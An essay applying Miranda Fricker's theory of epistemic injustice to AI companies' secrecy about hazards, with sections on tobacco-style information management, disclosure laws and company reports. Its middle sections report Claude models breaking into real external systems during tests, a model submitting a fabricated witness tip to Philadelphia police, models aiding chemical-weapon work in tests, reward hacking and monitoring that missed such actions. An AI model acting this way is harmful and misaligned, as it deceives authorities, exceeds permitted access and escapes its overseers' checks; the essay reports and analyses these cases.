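# Is corporate secrecy about AI hazards an epistemic injustice?

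## What is epistemic injustice in Fricker's account?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term and developed its best-known theory in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice: Power and the Ethics of Knowing*, which describes two forms. In testimonial injustice, a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make an important experience of their own understood because their society lacks shared concepts for it. This gap exists because some group had too little part in forming the society's shared concepts.

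Companies that build advanced AI systems know things about the dangers of those systems, such as test results and internal risk estimates, that the people exposed to the dangers do not. Fricker's main examples of epistemic injustice involve prejudice against women and Black people, which seldom explains why a company keeps a test result secret. The secrecy might still be called an epistemic injustice because it withholds knowledge that matters to the people at risk. Whether the term fits depends on which parts of her account are essential and which belong only to the cases she cared about most.

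The philosopher Aidan McGlynn explains in *Epistemic Injustice*, a handbook chapter on Fricker's theory, that a person acts in their "capacity as a knower" when they inquire or reason to learn something, interpret what has happened to them, or pass on what they know by telling or teaching. Fricker later widened "knower" to "epistemic agent", which includes gathering evidence and gaining understanding as well as knowing.

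Others described such wrongs before Fricker. In *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, McWilliams points to earlier work by Black women, including Sojourner Truth in 1867, Anna Julia Cooper in 1892, and later Audre Lorde and Patricia Hill Collins. McWilliams warns against treating Fricker's book as the beginning of work on the topic.

### Testimonial injustice and power

Fricker (2007) opens her first chapter, *Testimonial Injustice*, with a scene from Anthony Minghella's screenplay for *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée, Marge Sherwood, suspects that his supposed friend Tom Ripley has murdered him. She has good grounds, because she has found Dickie's rings in Ripley's possession and Ripley's story about them is implausible. When she tells Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, he replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and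 then there are facts." Sherwood is right about Ripley. By dismissing her suspicion, Greenleaf misses the knowledge she offers and wrongs her as a giver of knowledge.

To explain how one remark can do this, Fricker develops a theory of power. Social power, as she defines it, is a capacity to control what other people do, and it depends on how the rest of society behaves. A traffic warden uses this power actively when she fines a driver and passively when drivers park legally because they know she could fine them. She still has it when a reckless driver ignores her. Her power is agential, meaning that a particular person, group or institution exercises it over others. Even agential power depends on the cooperation of third parties. A university teacher could not control students through grades if employers ignored those grades.

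Power can also be purely structural, controlling what a group of people do without any particular agent exercising it. Fricker's example is a social group whose members, for complicated social reasons, tend not to vote. Nobody in particular is excluding them, but their interests can become politically expendable as a result. She finds historical examples in the work of Michel Foucault, who described how medicine and law came to classify certain criminals as a new type, the "delinquent", without any one person or institution imposing the change.

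Greenleaf uses identity power against Sherwood, a kind of social power that works through shared ideas of what it means to be a woman or a man, gay or straight, young or old. He draws on a stereotype of women as intuitive and therefore not very rational. He need not know that he is doing it, and Fricker allows that he may mean well, since Sherwood is under great strain. Sherwood could know that the stereotype is false and still fall silent, because identity power operates on the collective imagination and can govern what people do despite what they believe. In a society where women never challenged a man's word, Greenleaf would have silenced her without saying anything.

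Fricker's gravest case comes from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial for raping Mayella Ewell, a white girl. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that her attacker led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm has been useless since a childhood accident. Robinson testifies that he used to help Ewell with her chores because he felt sorry for her. This badly hurts his case because white Maycomb will not tolerate a Black man's pity for a white woman. The all-white jury convicts him. Prison guards later shoot him dead and say he was trying to escape.

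Fricker insists that the jurors really do disbelieve Robinson, rather than privately thinking him innocent and convicting him anyway. Finch seems to expect this, since he ends his speech by murmuring "In the name of God, believe him." A jury that believed Robinson and still convicted him would also have done him a terrible injustice, but the testimonial injustice lies in how the jurors judge his credibility, before they decide on a verdict.

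### Deficits, prejudice and honest mistakes

A credibility deficit occurs when a speaker receives less credibility than they are due. Fricker thinks the hearer's obligation is simple in principle, which is to match the credibility they give to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. She therefore denies that credibility is a good to be distributed like wealth or health care. Those goods can run short, people compete for them, and it takes a theory of justice to settle who should get how much. Credibility is not generally scarce, and the right amount is whatever the evidence supports.

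McGlynn reports that José Medina disputes part of this. Medina thinks credibility is comparative, and that the jury's excessive trust in Ewell and the prosecutor helped lower its trust in Robinson. Tommy Curry replies that the jurors hardly needed to believe the Ewells, given how they already saw a Black man accused of rape.

Too much credibility is usually an advantage, and in 2007 Fricker did not count any single instance of it as a testimonial injustice. She did allow an unusual exception for its cumulative effect. Suppose a member of a ruling elite hears from childhood that his opinions are excellent, and grows so arrogant that he can no longer take criticism. The people around him have made a fool of him, and over the years their praise may wrong him as a knower, even though no single compliment does.

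Fricker holds that a credibility deficit is an injustice only if there is something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement, and her candidate is prejudice. To show that an honest mistake is different, she imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a position in moral philosophy, the ethicist gives his view less weight than she would give a colleague's, although he is in fact an ethicist employed in a medical department. Fricker sees this as bad luck rather than injustice. She still finds no injustice if the web search was hopelessly careless, because a stupid mistake puts the hearer at fault as an inquirer but does not insult the speaker or undermine him as a knower. Fricker concedes that the matter is largely one of terminology, and that others may prefer to speak of a weak form of testimonial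 injustice where the error is innocent.

In Fricker's account, a prejudice is a judgement that someone forms or keeps without proper regard to the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts an example that Fricker borrowed from Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone believes that women are poor at abstract thought, and he meets nothing to suggest otherwise. His belief is false but not irrational. If he still holds it after studying beside very able women at university, he is prejudiced. In the cases that most concern Fricker, people resist the evidence from a bad motive, such as contempt for the group or an interest in keeping it down.

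Several critics think that Fricker excuses too many hearers. In one of her examples, a truthful man avoids eye contact and keeps pausing out of discomfort, and his audience reasonably takes him for a liar. Fricker calls this bad luck. Ishani Maitra changes the speaker to a woman reporting a rape and the hearer to a police officer, who dismisses her because of her shifty manner and checks nothing. The officer seems to wrong her, even if shiftiness is generally a reliable sign of lying. McGlynn grants that the officer has also failed in a professional duty, which might partly explain our reaction, but suspects that we would judge a hearer without that duty the same way. Kristie Dotson's rival account doesn't require prejudice. It focuses on harmful ignorance across a whole subject, which may come from never having tried to learn about certain people. The objection is strong because, if inexcusable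 ignorance can do to a speaker what prejudice does, then prejudice is only one cause of the wrong that Fricker set out to explain, even though her definition requires it.

### Which prejudices count

Fricker's general definition of testimonial injustice, "prejudicial credibility deficit", is broader than is often assumed because it is not limited to prejudice about social identity. She gives the example of science journal referees who are dogmatically hostile to a certain research method and so give authors who use it less credibility than they should. Fricker counts this as a testimonial injustice, although the prejudice is against a method and not a type of person.

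Fricker brings in identity prejudice, meaning prejudice against people because of their social type, only when she picks out the central case of testimonial injustice. McGlynn observes in a footnote that the later literature has mostly missed or ignored this, and admits to having missed it too. McWilliams, for example, begins a survey of the field by describing testimonial injustice as an identity-prejudicial credibility deficit. The difference matters for cases that involve no racism or sexism, because they can still meet Fricker's definition, though only if they involve some other prejudice.

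Some prejudices follow a person through many parts of life. Racial prejudice affects how the jury hears Robinson, and it also affects the work he can get, where he can live and how the law treats him. Fricker calls such prejudices tracker prejudices. She calls a testimonial injustice systematic when a tracker prejudice produces it, because the same prejudice also causes other kinds of injustice. The journal's authors suffer an incidental testimonial injustice, since the referees' hostility may wreck a career but will not affect how a bank or a court treats them. Fricker focuses on systematic cases, and therefore on identity, because she wants to know how epistemic injustice fits into the wider pattern of social injustice.

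Identity prejudice can cause incidental injustice as well as systematic injustice. A philosopher of science told Fricker about a large conference where the working scientists held the few philosophers present in some disdain and discounted what they said. This was identity prejudice because it targeted people for being philosophers, but the injustice was incidental because the prejudice didn't extend beyond the conference. An incidental injustice can still ruin someone's life if it recurs often enough in a project that gives that life its point. Fricker calls injustice that continues over time "persistent", and the injustice Robinson suffers is both systematic and persistent.

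### The primary harm

Sherwood and Robinson suffer very different consequences, but Fricker wants to identify what hearers did to both of them. In every testimonial injustice, the hearer wrongs the speaker as a giver of knowledge, which Fricker calls the primary harm. Secondary harms may follow, such as a wrongful conviction, a missed promotion or a gradual loss of confidence in one's own mind.

Fricker explains this using the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information. An informant is someone who tells you things, while a source of information is anything you can learn from. For example, you can learn a tree's age from the rings in its stump, or learn that it is raining from a guest who arrives bedraggled and shaking an umbrella. A person can be both, and it isn't wrong in itself to treat someone as a source of information. But a hearer who, out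 of prejudice, will not treat a speaker as an informant treats them as only a source of information. Fricker calls this epistemic objectification, because the hearer treats a person as an inert object that takes no part in inquiring or telling others things.

The main criticism is that many victims of testimonial injustice are not treated as inert. The jurors in Maycomb think Robinson knows what happened at the Ewells' house and is lying about it, and only an agent can lie. Emmalon Davis adds cases of too much credibility, such as the Asian-American student whose classmates assume she can answer any mathematics question. They ask for her answers, so they hardly treat her as inert, but they treat her as interchangeable with any other member of her group.

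Some critics have concluded that the primary harm is treating the speaker as a lesser kind of person, an "epistemic other", and not as an object. McGlynn prefers to keep objectification but broaden it, since we can treat people as objects without treating them as inert, for example by treating them as interchangeable. McGlynn also doubts that any single account will fit every case. Fricker relies on the primary harm to explain why testimonial injustice is a distinctively epistemic wrong, so without an agreed account of that harm, there is no agreed test for whether a new candidate is a wrong of the same kind.

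### Hermeneutical injustice

In her later *Preface to the German edition of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2023) summarizes testimonial injustice as an unjust deficit of credibility and hermeneutical injustice as an unjust deficit of intelligibility. Someone who suffers a deficit of intelligibility cannot make something intelligible to other people, and sometimes not even to herself.

Fricker's best-known example comes from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s, and a professor there sexually harassed her. The phrase "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Wood suffered from stress and eventually quit, and she failed to get unemployment insurance because she could not explain why she had left. A group of women, including the two lawyers handling her appeal, then met to find a name for what had happened to her, and a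 member of the group, Lin Farley, came up with the phrase. Some philosophers dispute the claim that Wood did not understand her own experience, but either way, she had trouble getting officials to understand it.

Everyone lacked the concept of sexual harassment, including the professor, but the gap did him no harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fricker's comparison with a state that gives everyone free health care but leaves out dentistry. All citizens face the same gap in provision, but it hurts those who cannot pay a dentist.

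The disadvantage is an injustice only if the gap results from what Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation, in which a group takes less than an equal part in the practices that produce shared concepts, such as journalism, politics, law and academic research. Women had little say in those practices before the 1970s, so shared concepts suited men's experience better than theirs. When the gap has another cause, Fricker regards the disadvantage as bad luck. For example, someone may be unable to explain their own behaviour because nobody has yet identified their medical condition.

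Hermeneutical injustice can also be incidental. Joe Rose, in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is an educated, straight white man who cannot get others to understand what it is like to be stalked by a deluded stranger. Fricker counts him as marginalised, but only temporarily and in this one part of his life. McGlynn finds it hard to see what principle would count Rose as a victim of hermeneutical injustice but not the person with the unnamed illness, and Fricker's verdicts do look uneven here.

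The two kinds of injustice differ most sharply in whether someone commits them. Testimonial injustice is committed by a person, though that person is not always to blame. Fricker excuses Greenleaf because the prejudice was so widespread in his society that he could hardly have escaped it. In her view, no one commits hermeneutical injustice, which is purely structural, like the exclusion of the group that does not vote.

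Fricker's claim that hermeneutical injustice has no culprit may hold for Wood, since no one had the concept she needed. It is less convincing for Wendy Sanford, another woman in Brownmiller's memoir, who blamed herself for her misery after giving birth until a workshop taught her about postpartum depression. Other people already had that concept, though it had not reached her. If somebody had deliberately kept it from her, McGlynn sees no clear reason to deny that this person would have done her a hermeneutical injustice. Federico Luzzi has described real cases of roughly that form, in which carers lie to people born with intersex conditions about the surgery they had as babies. Secrecy also involves somebody who withholds knowledge, so whether it can be a hermeneutical injustice depends largely on whether Fricker was right to rule culprits out.

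### Unequal access to information

Neither kind of injustice is simply a matter of knowing less than other people. On the first page of her book, Fricker set aside the unfair distribution of information and education. She wrote that there is "nothing very distinctively epistemic about it", because it is largely incidental that the good being distributed is an epistemic one. People have very unequal access to schools, books, the internet and expert advice, and McGlynn remarks that a newcomer might expect this to be a paradigm of epistemic injustice.

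Fricker thought inequalities in access to information mattered, but she reasoned that a general theory of fair distribution can deal with them because they have the same form as unfair shares of housing or health care. Greenleaf slighted Sherwood as a knower, but someone can receive too little information without being slighted in that way.

In the 2023 preface, Fricker describes the imaginary "State of Nature" that she adapted from Craig, a minimal community in which people need information and must work out whom to ask. She writes that some people in such a community are bound to have motives to deceive or to withhold information, and some are bound to be prejudiced against outsiders. She developed her idea of testimonial injustice from the prejudice rather than from the motives to deceive or withhold.

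On the 2007 account, then, a company does not commit an epistemic injustice merely because it knows of a hazard and leaves the people exposed to it with less information than they ought to have. Fricker has since accepted a distributive kind of epistemic injustice, though in 2017 she also set limits on what the concept should cover.

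## What do AI firms keep secret about hazards?

Fricker built her theory on prejudice rather than on withholding information, so her examples do little to explain a company's silence about a danger. The company may know about a hazard and refuse to disclose it, it may be able to find out but not have looked, or nobody may understand the hazard yet. The word "secrecy" suggests only the first case. The people exposed are equally ignorant in all three, but the company's part in their ignorance differs.

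### Withheld, uninvestigated and unknown hazards

The tobacco industry is a clear example of withholding. In 1953 a paper written for the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds described possible cancer-causing agents in tobacco. The Guardian's *Chemical industry used big tobacco's tactics to conceal evidence of PFAS risks* reports that the public did not see the paper for decades, during which the industry denied that tobacco contained harmful agents. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a paper on outside scrutiny of advanced AI, says the tobacco companies' concealment lasted about fifty years and predicts that AI developers will face similar incentives.

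In an AI company, the equivalent of the 1953 paper might be unpublished research, logs from internal monitoring, or the findings of a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The forum post *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message* reports that Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, gave these examples in a 2026 talk. Outsiders rarely know what such files contain. Most of the cases they know about are ones that a company eventually disclosed, and these may not be typical.

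A company can also have evidence of a hazard without knowing about the hazard. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had broken into real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did.

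Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding any other case as serious. Anthropic apparently did not know about the January break-in before August, so it does not seem to have been hiding it. But unlike the owners of the affected system, it had the records and the means to search them.

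Nobody can yet describe some other hazards accurately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) because the technology changes so quickly. Most standards for managing AI risk predate these systems. If no one can reliably estimate how likely a model is to behave dangerously in a new setting, a company cannot disclose that likelihood, but it can disclose that it does not know.

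People often call AI systems black boxes because it is hard to tell from their inner workings why they produce a particular output. Nelson distinguishes between uncertainty about these systems that may be impossible to remove, uncertainty that enough money and attention would resolve, and uncertainty that exists only outside the company. Nelson argues that AI companies seem to blur these differences on purpose. If a company answers every awkward question by saying its system is a black box, the public cannot tell which questions it could have answered. Nelson's post quotes no company doing this, so it supports the distinction better than it supports the accusation.

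As methods improve, some hazards also move from unknown to uninvestigated, because firms become able to look for them. No team of people could have read 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic could scan them automatically and have Claude read the suspicious ones. As searches like this get cheaper, firms can less plausibly claim that they could not have known about a hazard.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

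In a 2026 incident, Anthropic did not know for a long time what its model had done, and then knew for a short time before the affected people did. On the night of July 18, the company was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases.

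The model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of a perpetrator. The test instructions barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not bar it from submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account.

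Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also reports that the discovery took more than two months. Anthropic notified the police on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

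The public learned of the incident on October 9, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described it along with other cases in which Claude had done things it should not have on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name any of the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked not to be named. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in their own statement.

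That statement called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the September date is right, most of the delay was in detection, because the tip went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for 72 days. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police and eleven to tell the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had known all along.

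Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its report as "minimal". It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour, in effect admitting that the monitoring had not been good enough. The police said no detective ever saw the tip, which supports Anthropic's description of the impact. But they objected that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and said technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

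Anthropic withheld information from the police only during the nine days. A company needs some time to check what it has found, and nine days is short compared with the tobacco companies' fifty years. The 72 days raise the separate question of whether a company that lets a model act on other people's websites owes the owners a prompt check of what the model did there.

### Four ways of managing information

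Companies can keep the public from learning about a hazard without hiding a document. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four practices that obstruct the understanding of risk. They argue that AI developers often control how people produce and share evidence about risk, and may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort it. This claim about opportunity and motive doesn't establish that any particular AI company has behaved as the tobacco companies did.

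The first practice is to influence which research is done and how. Internal documents from several industries, including pharmaceuticals, show that companies have influenced the science on their own products. An AI company has even more control, because it decides which tests to run on an unreleased model and which records to keep.

Those decisions can leave evidence unrecorded even when nobody intends it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. This looks like an accident, and Anthropic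 published the figures itself, but the missing logs make it harder to find out whether anyone misused the models.

Companies also control who sees the evidence. Lamontagne (2023) describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed previously secret documents from DuPont and 3M, the largest makers of the "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, and concluded that the industry had discovered the chemicals' harms to health and suppressed what it knew. AI companies can control access through contracts that silence staff, or by delaying disclosure. Nelson gives the example of a company that publishes important safety information on the day it releases a model, which leaves outsiders no time to respond beforehand.

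A third practice is to influence how much people trust evidence of risk and how they interpret it. Tobacco companies fraudulently claimed that their products were safe. AI companies often have a less dramatic advantage, which is that only they can judge their own incidents. When Anthropic called the impact of its model's actions minimal and did not name the organisations involved, most readers had to take its word for it. The police in Philadelphia could check their own records, but readers had no similar way to check the claim for the unnamed agencies, even if Anthropic had a good reason not to name them.

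Finally, a company can avoid acknowledging a risk, or acknowledge it only in part. The tobacco industry did this for decades by publicly denying the risks of smoking. AI companies seldom deny a risk outright, but many don't mention it in their public documents.

A company is being secretive in the ordinary sense only when it controls who sees the evidence. A company that never commissions a study has no result to hide, and casting doubt on a published study doesn't hide it. An account of epistemic injustice that covers only withheld facts would therefore miss much of what worries Ezell and Bucknall.

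### What companies acknowledge in public

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) measured how many large companies acknowledge AI risks. Its sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, plus another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for statements recognising any of 24 AI risks. A language model classified each passage, and people then checked every result. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

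Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval, 54% to 70%). Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

The researchers compared these results with a survey in which 272 AI risk experts judged the same 24 risks over three rounds. Almost no company mentioned several of the risks the experts thought most severe, such as AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities and developers racing each other at the expense of safety. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI much of the responsibility for addressing the risks. Of the developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system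 pursues goals its developers did not intend.

These numbers show how little companies disclose, not how much they know. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention one and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, which at the time included Anthropic and OpenAI. And failing to mention a type of risk is different from withholding evidence about it. Anyone can read about misalignment elsewhere, but if a company doesn't disclose how its own model behaved in a test, the public may have no other way to find out.

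The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including how they built them and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. The index also covers much besides hazards, such as training data, so a low score is only indirect evidence that a company is hiding a danger.

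The gap between the highest and lowest scores does show that commercial developers can disclose much more than some of them do.

### What companies publish voluntarily

Some developers publish a great deal about the hazards of their systems. Anthropic issues a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments it wrote for itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the safety tests the company ran before release, including tests for "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. It was also the first of Anthropic's system cards to include a detailed assessment of possible misalignment.

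AI firms sometimes publish unflattering results. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its latest models were more open to misuse in certain tests where they operated a computer. In some cases the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour. Any account of corporate secrecy about AI has to allow for these disclosures, which a company determined to hide every hazard would hardly make.

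A company that publishes voluntarily still decides what to include and when to publish. Voluntary publication also distorts comparisons between companies. Much of the detailed evidence about incidents concerns Anthropic, at least partly because it searched its records and published what it found. Someone who counted reported incidents might rank a company that searched thoroughly as worse than one that never searched.

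### What the law requires

Mandatory disclosure can change how companies behave as well as inform the public. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. Laws on advanced AI now require some disclosure, but much of the information about hazards goes to officials rather than the public.

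| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, with some redactions allowed | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | The developer's safety framework, with some redactions allowed | Reports of safety incidents, due within 72 hours |
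| The European Union's AI Act | Notices to people who are dealing with an AI system, and a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model | Technical documentation and, for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, reports of serious incidents |

California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers of frontier models. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. The reports to the office are exempt from the state's public records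 law. From 2027 the office is to publish an anonymised summary each year, from which people may learn what kinds of incident occur but not whether a particular incident affected them.

Saeri and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act does not require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create. A person in Europe may therefore be told that they are talking to a machine, but not what its developer found when testing it.

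These laws do more about withheld hazards than about uninvestigated ones. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that discovers none has no duty to report. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries that follow from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A false murder tip that ended up in a spam folder does not appear to meet this definition. SB 53 therefore probably did not require Anthropic to tell the state or the Philadelphia police about the tip, even after Anthropic found it.

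## Does this secrecy meet Fricker's own conditions?

A company can wrong people by staying silent even if it breaks no disclosure law. On Fricker's original account, that wrong is an epistemic injustice only if it is testimonial or hermeneutical.

### Who is the disbelieved speaker?

Testimonial injustice requires a speaker whom someone disbelieves. When a company withholds a test result, the company would be the speaker and the public its audience. Nobody has judged the public's word, because the public hasn't said anything, so there is no credibility deficit even if the company's managers despise the public.

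In *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) counts as testimony not only factual reports but also opinions, suggestions and, following Christopher Hookway, questions that contribute to a shared inquiry. Suppose a teacher asks a company whether its tutoring software has ever given children dangerous advice. If the staff ignore her because they think teachers know nothing about technology, they may do her a testimonial injustice. But if they refuse to answer because they know the answer is yes, they have not underrated her question.

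Secrecy can also make other people doubt someone who is right. Suppose a former employee warns of a hazard while the company withholds the evidence that would support her. Listeners who doubt her may be giving her as much credibility as their evidence supports. In Fricker's terms, they make an innocent error, like the ethicist who mistook a colleague for a medic. The company set them up to make this error, but it did not result from anyone's prejudice.

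The company might go further and play on a prejudice, for example by hinting to reporters that the employee is hysterical. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, returns to *The Talented Mr Ripley* to distinguish the two wrongs in such a case. Ripley keeps making dismissive or falsely sympathetic remarks about Marge Sherwood to Herbert Greenleaf, and these feed Greenleaf's sexism until he can no longer take her suspicions seriously. Fricker holds that only Greenleaf commits a testimonial injustice, because he misjudges Marge, whereas Ripley knows she is right about him. Fricker suggests calling what Ripley does a kind of intentional gaslighting. A company that discredits a critic it knows to be right is in Ripley's position, but a company that only withholds a test result has not manipulated anyone's opinion of a speaker.

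Fricker also recognises "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps people from being asked for their views. A company that decides alone how serious an incident was may overlook what the people affected know. The Philadelphia police, for example, know what a false tip can do to a murder investigation. But they could complain about not being consulted even if the company published everything it had, so the complaint is not really about secrecy.

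### Clanchy's four conditions

Hermeneutical injustice looks more promising because it does not depend on anyone disbelieving anyone. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, breaks Fricker's account into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A person has an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone, possibly to themselves.
2. A gap in shared concepts hinders their attempt, so the interest goes unsatisfied.
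3. The gap results from the hermeneutical marginalisation of some group.
4. The person belongs to that group.

Carmita Wood's case meets all four conditions. When an official asked why she had quit her job, she could say only that her reasons were "personal". Clanchy explains why the words she had did not fit by using Rachel Fraser's idea that a concept serves a speaker well when it leads the listener to the conclusions the speaker needs. An official told that a professor had made Wood uncomfortable would not have concluded that she deserved unemployment insurance, but one told that he had sexually harassed her might have.

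Joe Rose, the stalking victim in *Enduring Love*, is a difficult case for the membership condition. Rose phones the police to report that a man called Jed Parry is harassing him. The officer works through a list of questions, asking whether Parry has hurt Rose, threatened him or his property, or tried to blackmail him. Parry has done none of these things. He phones at all hours, stands outside Rose's home and wants to convert him to Christianity. The officer replies that the country has religious freedom and ends the call. Parry's behaviour later escalates to attempted murder.

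Fricker thinks Rose suffers an injustice, so she has to treat him as marginalised, in effect as a group of one. Clanchy finds this implausible. Besides his other advantages, Rose is a journalist, and Fricker lists journalism among the professions that are sources of shared concepts. As evidence that he is marginalised, Fricker cites the officer's dismissive remarks, but the officer makes them only after Rose has failed to explain himself. By 2016 Fricker herself was calling Rose's marginalisation "vanishingly minimal", if it existed at all.

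Clanchy instead identifies women as the marginalised group. Most stalking victims are women, but mainly men shaped the public idea of stalking. *The Washington Post* used the word in 1976 for a serial killer who followed women, and film reviewers then applied it to the killers in horror films. California passed the first American law against stalking in 1990, after a fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. An officer who learned the idea from these sources might picture a female celebrity in mortal danger, and so would not recognise Rose as a victim. On this account, Rose suffers collateral damage from the marginalisation of women.

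Clanchy imagines a man, Smith, whose boss sexually harasses him in the early 1970s and who fails to get unemployment benefits for the same reason as Wood. It would be odd to say that Wood suffered an injustice and Smith did not. Clanchy therefore drops the membership condition but keeps the requirement that some group's marginalisation caused the gap. Clanchy thinks that without such marginalisation, the failure to be understood would be harmful but not unjust.

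If Clanchy is right, the people exposed to AI hazards would not need to belong to a single marginalised group for the concept to apply to AI companies. That removes one obstacle, because these people include lawyers, journalists and legislators, and no such group contains them all.

The remaining conditions still rule out ordinary withholding. For nine days, Anthropic knew about the false tip and the Philadelphia police did not. The police lacked the fact that an AI model had filled in their form, but they had all the concepts they needed. Once Anthropic told them, they found the entry and complained about the delay in plain words. No group's marginalisation caused their ignorance. The police also had an interest in finding something out, whereas Wood and Rose wanted to communicate something.

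In *Speak No Evil*, Beverley draws a further requirement from Fricker's text: a hermeneutical injustice occurs only when someone tries to make a harmful experience intelligible. Someone who is not trying may still be marginalised, and so liable to suffer the injustice later. People who do not know that a hazard exists do not try to explain it, and if it has not yet harmed them, they have no harmful experience to explain. So the better a company keeps a hazard secret, the less likely the people exposed to it are to meet this requirement.

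### Missing facts and missing concepts

Fricker developed the contrast between facts and concepts in response to the philosopher Charles Mills's work on "white ignorance", his term for a motivated failure by white people, as a group, to recognise truths about the situation of black people. Fricker thinks white ignorance usually differs from hermeneutical injustice because the ignorant people are normally at fault and do not lack any concepts.

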